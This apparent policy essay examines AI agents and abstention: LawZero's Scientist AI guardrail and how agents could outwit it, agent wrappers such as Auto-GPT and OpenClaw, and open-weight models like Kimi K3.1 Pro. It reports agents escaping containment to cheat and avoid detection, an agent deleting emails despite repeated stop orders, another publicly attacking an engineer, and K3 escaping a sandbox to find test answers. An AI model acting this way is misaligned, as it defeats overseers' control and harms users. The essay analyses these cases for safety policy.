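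In the 2026 version, the guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. LawZero's example is a user who asks whether certain steps would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm, so it withholds the answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, answering would raise the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7, a factor of about 42. The guardrail compares the natural logarithm of this factor, about 3.7, with its threshold.

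The rule limits how much an answer can multiply the odds of disaster, so it becomes more permissive as the existing risk rises. An answer that raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, while one that raises it from 50% to 60% multiplies them by only 1.5. A threshold set between the two would block the first answer and allow the second, although the second adds ten times as much risk. If other people's agents have already made disaster likely, this guardrail will allow answers that add more risk.

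Small risks can also add up. If each of a hundred actions raises the log-odds by 0.05, and the threshold is 0.1, the guardrail approves them all. Together they could multiply the odds by about 148, which turns a risk of one in ten thousand into about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest a shared risk budget for the whole series of actions. The problem matters most when the guardrail is used on an agent, because an agent takes many more actions than a person asks questions.

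The guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find harmful actions that the guardrail rates as safe. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says LawZero first has to demonstrate its method, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to train a guardrail on the scale of the leading models. Developers would have to keep improving the guardrail, since one that matches this year's agents may be too weak for next year's.

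Even a perfect guardrail works only on systems where someone installs it. In LawZero's design, the guardrail is ordinary code around the predictor that either passes on its probability or replaces it with a refusal. Anyone who has the predictor on their own hardware can leave that code out, and the guardrail has no effect on a defector who builds an agent from another model.

How much this matters depends on which developer refuses. In the earlier example, four developers each have a 0.5% chance per year of defecting, and a fifth has an 8% chance. Suppose that one defection in ten leads to catastrophe, and that a guardrail cuts this to one in a hundred for any developer that installs it.

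| Developers with a guardrail | Chance of catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| The four cautious ones | 7.9% |
| Only the fifth | 2.8% |
| All five | 1.0% |

The four most willing customers buy very little safety between them. If the fifth developer is merely careless, it may accept a guardrail that is cheap and easy to use, and this is the best case for LawZero's tool. If it objects to the restriction or wants to do harm, somebody has to compel it. A law could do so for companies that obey laws, and cloud providers could refuse to run agents without a guardrail. Neither reaches a secret state programme with its own machines. Bengio himself doesn't rely on software alone. He told AFP, in BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), that the world needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, and there he meant political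 ones. (The 2025 plan also mentions that humanity might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend it against a rogue one.)

### Whether safe benefits make agreement easier

Bengio and colleagues have a more promising reply to the objection. They accept that only global coordination can stop the race to build agents. They hope a safe source of many of AI's benefits would make coordination easier, because countries would give up less by agreeing to do without agents.

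Say a company could earn 100 from agents and nothing from abstaining. A regulator who catches half of all violators would have to fine them more than 200 to make building agents unprofitable. If the company could earn 80 from Scientist AI, it would gain only 20 by switching to agents, and a fine above 40 would be enough. A treaty might then hold with much weaker enforcement.

The assumption that most benefits survive without agents is most plausible in science. Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle in which the system proposes theories and finds the experiment that would best tell them apart, and people carry it out. If thirst and rot are equally likely explanations for the basil's condition, the owner might lift the plant out and look for brown roots. If brown roots are 95% likely under rot and 5% likely under thirst, looking provides about 0.7 of the 1 bit needed to settle the question.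 A test whose results are equally likely under both theories provides none. This partly answers Gwern's argument that agents learn faster by choosing their own data, since a system without goals can also choose informative experiments.

But much of what customers pay agents for is carrying out tasks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many human tasks require agency, and they cite an estimate of $10 quadrillion for the value of human-level AI. Nobody knows how much of that value would remain if people had to carry out every action. If the remaining value in the example is 20 instead of 80, the fine has to exceed 160, and Scientist AI no longer makes the treaty much easier.

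A lone defector may also earn more than it would in a market where everyone sells agents. If it takes its rivals' customers and earns 300, for example, Scientist AI reduces the gain from defecting only from 300 to 220. It makes even less difference to an army that wants agents for war, or to people who would be glad to see AI replace humanity. Like any powerful predictor, Scientist AI could also make defection easier if more people had access to it. The claim is most plausible for companies that want a comfortable business and would rather not risk everyone's lives. There may be many such companies, and an agreement that kept them all from defecting would at least slow unravelling.

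### The safety case and its critics

If Scientist AI isn't safe, the people who build it instead of agents are also a source of danger. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a similar worry in 2016, that a theory that explains the data well might also contain goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a theory would be longer, and that the system favours short ones. Ten extra bits of description make a theory 1,024 times less probable before any data is considered.

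That penalty applies only once, while evidence keeps accumulating. If a theory gives each observation just 1% more probability than its rival, it gains a factor of about 21,000 after a thousand observations, which easily outweighs a ten-bit penalty. The reply therefore depends on a further claim, that theories with hidden goals predict worse because scheming uses up computing power. Bengio and colleagues find this likely but say it needs more research.

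The 2026 safety case takes a different route. Training starts from a random network and ends with one predictor out of a vast number of possible ones, a few of which would cause serious harm even behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues sort all the possible predictors into groups with similar training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most

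C × R

The proof takes only a few lines, but it is harder to show that both numbers are small. For R, the paper argues that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In its example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The paper uses this figure only to give a sense of scale, because a single hidden goal could produce every error at once. It argues that the pattern of errors would still be rare, whatever its cause.

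C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for what its answers bring about. The paper formalises this as a symmetry called consequence-invariance: if the past leaves two futures equally likely, swapping them must not change how training treats a predictor. In the paper's example, a number drifts up or down from zero, and published forecasts can nudge it. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. As the paper acknowledges, the protection has gaps, since the predictor could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

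Nobody can calculate C or R for a real system. Experiments could show that R is too large, but could not certify that it is small. The paper also describes its solution to a problem that Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021, how to get a system to report what it has learned, as only partial, because a network might hold knowledge that it can't express in words. The paper's argument is a serious attempt at something that makers of ordinary language models have not offered, but it supports the objection's first premise only as far as these assumptions hold.

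Doubts about whether the design can compete are at least as strong. Gwern would expect it to lose customers to agents, no matter how honest its answers are. The long-term plan is to train it from scratch on text already sorted into facts and claims, but the 2026 paper lists requirements for the sorting process without giving a finished method. The world model also isn't guaranteed to find the best theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for every mountain on Earth with poor eyesight and an altimeter.

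### LawZero's progress

LawZero has grown quickly for a nonprofit. It started in June 2025 with a reported US$30 million (McIntyre, 2025, *Yoshua Bengio launches research group to build safer AI agents*), and a grant from the Gates Foundation helped bring the total above US$35 million. In July 2026, NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero planned to use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026). In September, LawZero announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, several times the total it had raised by the time of the Gates grant (LawZero, 2026).

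It was still small that summer, with about 40 staff. Its managers said in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) that they hoped to reach 100 within a year and had not decided what their eventual product would be. Their immediate goal was a guardrail that other companies could attach to existing models. For comparison, the article puts OpenAI's valuation in March at US$852 billion.

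LawZero has published much more theory than measurement. When it released the safety case in July, it was still proposing experiments to test the assumptions. Fornasiere and colleagues have reported experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. The result may help researchers who study whether models can detect that they are in training, but it doesn't test whether Scientist AI works.

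In the meantime, the guardrail has many agents to check. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September 2026, describes agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and had tried to avoid detection. LawZero says it is now researching agents of its own. Its researchers want to put any agency in separate code that people can inspect, with the predictor as a guardrail. A strict policy of abstention would forbid these agents too, once they were capable enough.

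## From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw, agents built by single programmers

One programmer wrote Auto-GPT, which Bengio gave as an example of a language model turned into an agent, and published it sixteen days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Another programmer started OpenClaw in November 2025. It does much the same with later models, and people in China queued for help installing it. Each man wrote a wrapper program around models that companies had already trained, so the two cases help show how much of an agent one person can supply.

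### How a wrapper program works

Suppose a woman in Graz wants a weekend in Trieste for under €300. She gives this goal to a wrapper program that has access to a train timetable, a hotel search and her calendar. The program then does the following.

1. It assembles a text containing the goal, a list of the tools, a record of everything done so far and a request for the next action in a fixed format.
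2. It sends this text to the model, which returns more text, such as a request to look up trains on Friday after 5 p.m.
3. It checks that the request matches one of the tools and runs the search.
4. It adds the request and the result to the record.
5. It returns to the first step, and stops when the model sends back a finished plan or when it reaches a limit on steps or spending.

The model only produces text, and the program does everything else. If the woman adds a payment tool, the same loop can book the hotel.

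The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program has to send the whole record every time. If each step adds 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the twentieth call contains 10,000 tokens and all twenty contain 105,000 in total. At GPT-4's lowest price in 2023, 3 cents per thousand tokens of input, planning the weekend would have cost more than $3, compared with 1.5 cents for a single question of 500 tokens. The standard GPT-4 accepted only about 8,000 tokens at once, so the record would have exceeded that limit after sixteen steps. A program that drops the oldest entries to make room may search for the same trains again.

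Mistakes also compound over many steps. If each step has a 90% chance of going right and one mistake ruins the task, a twenty-step task succeeds only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A modest improvement in the model can therefore turn a useless agent into a useful one without any change to the loop.

### Auto-GPT

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals, and it could then search the web and work with files on its own. Auto-GPT soon topped the list of trending projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Richards's company raised $12 million that October. But the agent often got stuck repeating the same step or presented false information as fact. When a Wired journalist asked it for a public figure's email address, it failed to find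 the right one.

Within two weeks of the release, somebody set up a version named ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter rude remarks about people. This may have been a stunt, but it is evidence for the premise that somebody will eventually build a dangerous agent, because somebody gave an agent a murderous goal almost as soon as anyone with a paid OpenAI account could. ChaosGPT was too incompetent to be a threat, so q in the earlier formula was close to zero.

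### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had founded a software company, built the first prototype of OpenClaw in under an hour, according to the technology site Neurohive. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, calls a model such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and takes instructions through messaging apps like WhatsApp. It can clear an inbox, book a restaurant or check the user in for a flight, and it keeps running when nobody is messaging it.

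Steinberger did not work alone for long. The project's first recorded change was on 25 November. In mid-February, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted that it already had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

Estimates of OpenClaw's use vary widely. CFR's *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* cites the security company SecurityScorecard, which found 85,000 active copies in China and 48,900 in the United States in mid-March. *China's OpenClaw craze* (Fang, 2026) reports 20 million monthly users, about 150 times the two counts combined. Even if SecurityScorecard missed most installations, the gap is too large to take the higher figure at face value.

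The reported harm was mostly the kind that carelessly written software causes. One agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after its user gave it access to iMessage. A student discovered that his agent had made him a dating profile without asking. Cisco's security researchers tested an outside programmer's add-on and found that it secretly sent the user's data elsewhere. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that by April, people in China who had made money installing OpenClaw were instead being paid to remove it and recover files it had deleted.

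David Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns for a global halt to advanced AI development, describes two more worrying cases from the same period, though he does not name the software. In the first, from *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), a software engineer rejected an agent's code, and the agent published an article attacking him. In the other, an agent deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta and carried on after she repeatedly told it to stop. This was far from a catastrophe, since she was able to shut it down, but its failure to stop when told is a small example of what Bengio fears from much more capable agents.

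### What the loop adds and what the model adds

*GAIA* (2023) introduced a test of 466 questions that are simple for people but usually take several steps to answer. For one question, the system has to find a 2010 paper describing some Vietnamese specimens and then trace the city where they ended up. Level 1 questions are the easiest and Level 3 the hardest. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists the early scores.

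| Who or what answered | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.7% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Auto-GPT, using GPT-4 | 15.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins that a person chose for each question | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |

Auto-GPT's loop helped a little with the easy questions and not at all with the harder ones. Its Level 2 score corresponds to one right answer in 159, compared with three for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 did much better when a person picked its tools, which suggests that the tools were useful but the model was bad at choosing among them.

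Plain loops now work far better. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three wrappers on GAIA's first two levels. One wrapper was a plain loop in which the model alternates between planning and acting. On Level 2 it scored 56% with Claude Opus 4.7, about 69% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 76% with GPT-5.5. The best pairing of model and wrapper reached 86%, not far below people. The questions' answers are public, so the models may have seen them in training, and the loop had better tools than Auto-GPT. These advantages probably don't explain a rise from one question in 159 to more than half.

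Better wrappers also raise scores. In Starace's most extreme case, Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% in a wrapper that called it in separate roles to plan, act and review progress, though part of this gain may come from different tools. Opus gained more than the weaker Claude models on these questions, although Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on their wrappers. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of hard programming tasks in a standard wrapper and 55.4% in Anthropic's own.

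*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect from the wrapper in more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks. Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, and the choice of wrapper for 1.5%. But the study tested only two wrappers, both fairly simple, and three very different models, so it may understate the relative effect of wrappers.

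In their other, more informative experiment, they gave agents part of the record of an earlier successful run, which is more help than any normal wrapper provides. On routine tasks, such as setting up a machine-learning workflow, one or two successful steps were enough to improve the results. When the agent had to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify an unknown substance, only a nearly complete record helped. A wrapper can evidently help a model follow a familiar procedure, but it can't easily make up for poor judgement about what to try next.

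Developers have greatly expanded agentic training since 2023. If the lack of it held back Auto-GPT, models from before this expansion should do worst when they have to choose their own steps. Some software repair results, which *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects from several sources, fit this prediction.

| Model | Wrapper | Repairs completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SWE-agent, an open-ended loop | 23.2% |
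| GPT-4o | Agentless, a fixed procedure | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop | 52.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop | 76.8% |

Agentless takes a model through set stages, from finding the fault to testing the repair, so the model never has to decide what to do next. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 mainly for chat, did much better with Agentless than in an open-ended loop. Later models did well in a loop with hardly any features. Their ability to act over many steps seems to be in the models themselves and isn't tied to one company's software. In a test described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek kept its model and the tasks the same and changed only the wrapper, and the model's skills as an agent carried over well.

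The lack of agentic training was probably one important reason Auto-GPT was weak, but the comparisons can't show how important, because the newer models have also learned more from text and can read much longer records. A clean test would run one model in the same loop before and after agentic training. Even then, the answer might depend on the task, because model and wrapper work together. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that, in a test of reproducing scientific results, Opus 4.5 could solve every task with at least one of several wrappers, but no single wrapper was best for all the tasks.

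The model also affects how safe the agent is, so a programmer who builds an agent on somebody else's model gets that model's resistance to attack as well as its skills. OpenClaw's developers published the results of 272,000 crowdsourced attacks on agents, counting an attack as successful if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026), 0.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

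### How many people could defect

The number of potential defectors depends heavily on whether wrapping a capable non-agentic model in a loop is enough to make a dangerous agent. If only ten developers can afford to train a capable agent, and each has a 2% chance of defecting in a given year, the chance that at least one defects that year is 18%. If a loop is enough, anyone with access to a capable non-agentic model could defect. SecurityScorecard counted 133,900 copies of OpenClaw in two countries. If each copy belonged to a different person with a one in 100,000 chance per year of building a dangerous agent, the chance that at least one of them would do so in a given year is 74%, even though each person is 2,000 times less likely to defect than a developer in the first case.

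Steinberger built the first version of OpenClaw in an hour, but it relied on models that had already had expensive agentic training, so the short build time doesn't prove the second case. He said on a podcast in August that he had tuned the program closely to Anthropic's models to get the best performance. If every company had abstained from agentic training, he would have been in much the same position as Richards, though with a better predictor to put in the loop. OpenClaw shows that one person can do the remaining work once a company has trained an agentic model and sells access to it.

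A non-agentic model may still be unsafe in some people's hands, however. No one knows how well a loop would work with a predictor far more capable than GPT-4, such as a finished Scientist AI. Agentless also shows that a programmer can make up for some of a model's missing agentic skill by writing out the steps in advance. This takes expertise and works for only one kind of task, but that may be enough for someone who wants to cause one kind of harm.

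The leading developers do not publish what agentic training costs them, so the size of the barrier is uncertain. It depends partly on how many attempts training takes and what each one costs. In Starace's experiment, the cheapest combination on Level 2 cost 23 cents per correct answer, or about 20 cents per attempt. At that price, training an agent on a million attempts would cost roughly $200,000, and a hundred million would cost $20 million. These figures are illustrative and use the prices that model providers charge their customers. They exclude the cost of designing tasks and of the computing needed to update the model, and tasks that take an agent hours would cost far more per attempt.

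On these figures, agentic training would be beyond most hobbyists but within reach of many companies and nearly any state. Perhaps hundreds of actors would then have to abstain, which is far better than hundreds of thousands but still more than the five or ten in the earlier examples. The barrier may also fall. A defector could train a predictor to imitate the records of other people's agents, which needs much less trial and error, or use the predictor to help design the training. Programmers are also trying to get more out of small models. *Mingbird* (2026) presents a wrapper for models of 2 and 4 billion parameters that run on an ordinary Windows computer.

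### How companies and governments responded to OpenClaw

Most companies responded to OpenClaw by joining in. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, and a new foundation took over the project. In China, the large cloud providers offered one-click installation within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 1,000 people lined up outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen one afternoon in March to have its engineers install the program on their laptops. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, likened OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing a product based on it. The speed of these responses resembles unravelling, although the companies were hardly abstaining before OpenClaw appeared, since they were already building agents.

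Many people ran OpenClaw on Claude through a monthly subscription, which made heavy use cheap. Anthropic changed its terms in February to forbid this, and on 4 April it told customers they would have to pay separately. Huxiu reports that the cost of running an agent rose several times over. Token prices matter a great deal for agents, which can need five to thirty times as many tokens for a task as a chat does, according to CFR. But users could switch to Chinese models, which cost between a fifth and a twentieth as much as American ones. In late February these models already handled 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that connects programs to many different models, according to China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (2026).

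The Chinese government restricted OpenClaw while also promoting it. In March, state agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office computers. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) says that some employees could not even have it on personal phones that used the company's network, while others only needed permission. The authorities feared data leaks and outside attacks. Meanwhile, cities such as Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering millions of yuan to companies that built products on OpenClaw. In May, three national bodies issued measures that encouraged the safe use of agents and listed nineteen areas in which to apply them.

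However, OpenClaw's popularity fell sharply. Weekly downloads from the main site for such software passed 1.5 million in mid-March but fell back to their pre-craze level by the end of August. Visits fell from a peak of about 28.8 million to 14.2 million in April and under 10 million by late August. The United States now has more active copies than China.

The Chinese restrictions probably had little to do with this decline, since they applied mainly to state workplaces and ordinary users could still install the program. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, attributes the decline largely to the difficulty of setting up the program and the price of tokens. Huxiu also cites competition from easier products and Anthropic's change of terms. Downloads peaked before Anthropic began charging separately in April, so the charge can't have started the decline, though it may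 well have deepened it.

People who stopped using OpenClaw may have moved to other agents. By August a rival open-source program, Hermes Agent, was gaining about 9,000 stars a week, compared with OpenClaw's 800. OpenAI's own agent, Codex, had passed 5 million weekly users in June, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, put its active users at 20 million in August. If a government banned one wrapper program, users could switch to another, and a programmer could write a new one in an afternoon.

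A company that runs a model on its own servers has more control over the agents built on it, because every wrapper that uses the model must call those servers. Anthropic used this control to change what customers paid, and it could also refuse to serve an agent altogether. It would lose that control over any model whose weights it published.

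## Kimi K3.1 Pro and what publishing a model's weights changes

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026. At first, everyone who used the model had to go through Moonshot. The company gave up that control on 4 November, when it published the model's weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model or train it further.

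### What K3.1 Pro does as an agent

K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Its score on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, was about 55, compared with 44 for K3, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). Moonshot didn't repeat the initial training on text, so this comes close to comparing one model before and after agentic training. (It isn't a perfect comparison, because K3 had already had some.)

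On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents do realistic jobs by typing commands into a computer, Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. When Alibaba launched a rival model in November, its charts for the same test gave Kimi K3.1 67.2% and Opus 5.5 only 59.6% (Stan 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba had no reason to flatter Moonshot, so Kimi's high score probably doesn't come from favourable test conditions. But the two companies' scores for Opus differ by about seven points, which shows how much the set-up matters.

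Moonshot also describes a long job in which it gave K3.1 Pro an anatomical model of the human body with 402 muscles and had it build a simulation of a person walking. At first the simulated person collapsed within seconds. Over 167 rounds of work, K3.1 Pro analysed its own experiments and adjusted the controls until the person could walk for 11.2 seconds. When changing the rewards didn't improve the arm movements, it ran tests on the simulator to find out why. Maier (2026) adds in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model found and corrected 36 errors in the calculations for the shoulder muscles. Moonshot chose this single example, but Auto-GPT could not do anything similar.

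The best closed models were at most slightly ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58.

### Why publication differs from other defections

A company that sells access to an agent can fix a fault for every user at once or switch the model off, and a government can order it to do so. Moonshot can still do this with its own service, but not with copies of the weights that people have downloaded. Those people can also train the model further and remove its safeguards. Moonshot published the weights under its own licence, but people can ignore the terms.

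When people find a fault in a model after its weights are published, the faulty version stays in circulation. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July. Constantin (2026) recalls in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that in August, K3 escaped a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and looked up the answers to a test online. The developer of a closed model could have retrained it and replaced the old version everywhere, but Moonshot could only publish a better model and hope that people switched.

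This makes tests before publication especially valuable. British and American government institutes tested K3's hacking skills after its launch but before the planned release of its weights. CAISI (2026), the American institute, reported that K3 was well behind the newest closed models. If the result had been alarming, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

Publishing a model's weights raises n, the number of actors in the defection formula. With five developers at 2% each, the yearly chance of at least one defection was 9.6%. Suppose one of them publishes a model that 45 other organisations can afford to train further. If each of these also has a 2% chance of defecting, the yearly chance rises to 63.6%. If each is only a tenth as likely to defect, it still rises to 17.4%. One company's decision causes the whole increase, and the company can't reverse it. This can happen even if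 the publisher is careful and well-meaning and never builds the dangerous agent itself.

### How far published models trail the leaders

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts back from the day a model's weights came out to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. It uses the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time.

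| Open-weights model | Weights published | Closed models reached this level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | May 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | September 2024 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | April 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day every day after publication until a better open model appears. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weights model, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

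Other estimates are somewhat longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, for an average gap of about four months. Mozilla's own estimate, based on how long a task models can complete, is 4.4 months. That task length has been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead means they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. When the best closed model can do a twelve-hour job, the best open one can do a job of about seven hours.

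On the same data, the length for open models has been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but such forecasts have a poor record. In June, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) extrapolated the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index to zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On that date, Raschka found K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, although on a different index.

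In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking this summer, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI later tested K3.1 Pro on three simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it found that the model performed comparably to one Anthropic had released in June, about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

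### How long abstention by the leaders alone would hold

If all the leading closed developers had agreed on 1 September 2026 to build nothing more capable than Fable 5.1, and Moonshot had not joined them, Moonshot would have published a model of that level 64 days later. K3.1 Pro came out 99 days after K3. If the next improvement took equally long, Moonshot would pass the agreed limit on 30 January 2027, five months after the others stopped. Any other company with enough computing power could have started work on the published model on 4 November.

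The next table assumes instead that the leaders all release a last model on 3 December 2026 and then stop.

| Lag | An open-weights model matches the leaders |
|---|---|
| 64 days, as for K3.1 Pro | 5 February 2027 |
| Four months, Epoch AI's average | Early April 2027 |
| 175 days, as for Amazon Ergo | 27 May 2027 |
| Seven months, AISI's highest figure for hacking | Early July 2027 |

A follower that matches the leaders hasn't yet broken the limit, and passing them could take much longer. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a method called distillation. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the test results on hacking support the accusation. If followers depend on such copying, they could still learn from the leaders' last model but would then have nothing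 better to copy. Raschka points out that the leaders may also have stronger private models, so followers may be further behind than the public scores suggest.

For these reasons, a real breach of the limit would probably come later than these dates. Still, twice the longest lag in the table is only fourteen months. That might be enough time to bring Moonshot and others into an agreement, but it is far too short for the leaders to rely on their own restraint.

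### Costly hardware and stronger rivals

One objection is that few people can run a model this large. At one byte per parameter, K3.1 Pro's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill 35 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model takes working memory as well. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, those 35 chips cost $105 an hour to rent, or about $5,000 for a weekend and $920,000 for a year. Training the model further would cost more.

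These prices rule out most hobbyists, at least for long projects, but not companies, governments or a criminal gang with one job in mind. Publishing a very large model therefore probably adds hundreds of potential defectors rather than hundreds of thousands. If a defector rents chips, the cloud provider might notice and refuse service, but a defector who owns the hardware doesn't face this check.

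A harder objection to answer is that an agent several months behind the strongest ones is harmless. Defenders with better systems may find and repair the weaknesses it would use, which would lower q, the chance that a defection ends in catastrophe. I think this objection has some force at present, but defenders don't automatically have the advantage. An agent that attacks a hospital only needs to be better than the hospital's defences, which may be years old.

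The objection also assumes that the leaders keep building. If they abstain, open models catch up within months, and no stronger agents exist to oppose them. People who favour abstention therefore can't rely on open models staying behind.

### Moonshot's partial restraint

As training continued, Moonshot found that K3.1 Pro was getting steadily better at breaking into software, even though nobody had set out to teach it this. According to Maier's summary, the skill came from security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. To limit this skill, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested how often the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system, within three attempts.

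| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. It matters even less to an attacker with several flaws to choose from. With two flaws, and if success on one doesn't affect the other, the released model would exploit at least one 96% of the time, compared with 99% without the removal. Much of the ability to attack software evidently comes with general programming skill, so a developer can't remove that ability without also giving up a good deal of the skill.

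The weakest-link problem applies to published models. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which also has open weights, solved more of the tasks than K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's restraint therefore lowered the best score available to anyone with the hardware from 90.5% to 85.7%, about half the drop in Moonshot's own score. If Moonshot had cut its model's skill back to K3's level, the best available score would still have been 85.7%.

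According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot explained its decision by saying that it tries not to publish any model that is better at hacking than every existing one, open or closed. The company said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's results broadly support this, since they put K3.1 Pro level with a closed model about five months older. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders check old software that gets little attention, and that new capabilities should spread gradually.

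This rule delays publication but doesn't limit how capable open models can eventually become. As closed models get better at hacking, the rule lets open ones catch up, so a model that breaks it this year could satisfy it next year. But if the leading closed developers stopped, the rule would stop open developers too, because they couldn't go beyond the best closed model. A similar rule for agents in general would make abstention by the leaders far more durable, but Moonshot hasn't proposed one. It removed some of K3.1 Pro's skill at one dangerous activity while spending heavily to make it a better agent, and a policy of abstention would mainly concern its work on agents.

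### Alibaba's decision on Qwen4-Max

Alibaba went further than Moonshot in November. In August it had published the weights of its previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had done so for a Max model, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). But when it launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, it kept the weights private and promised to publish only smaller models from the series. Stan reports that Alibaba also removed training data meant to improve attack skills and kept data on finding and fixing flaws.

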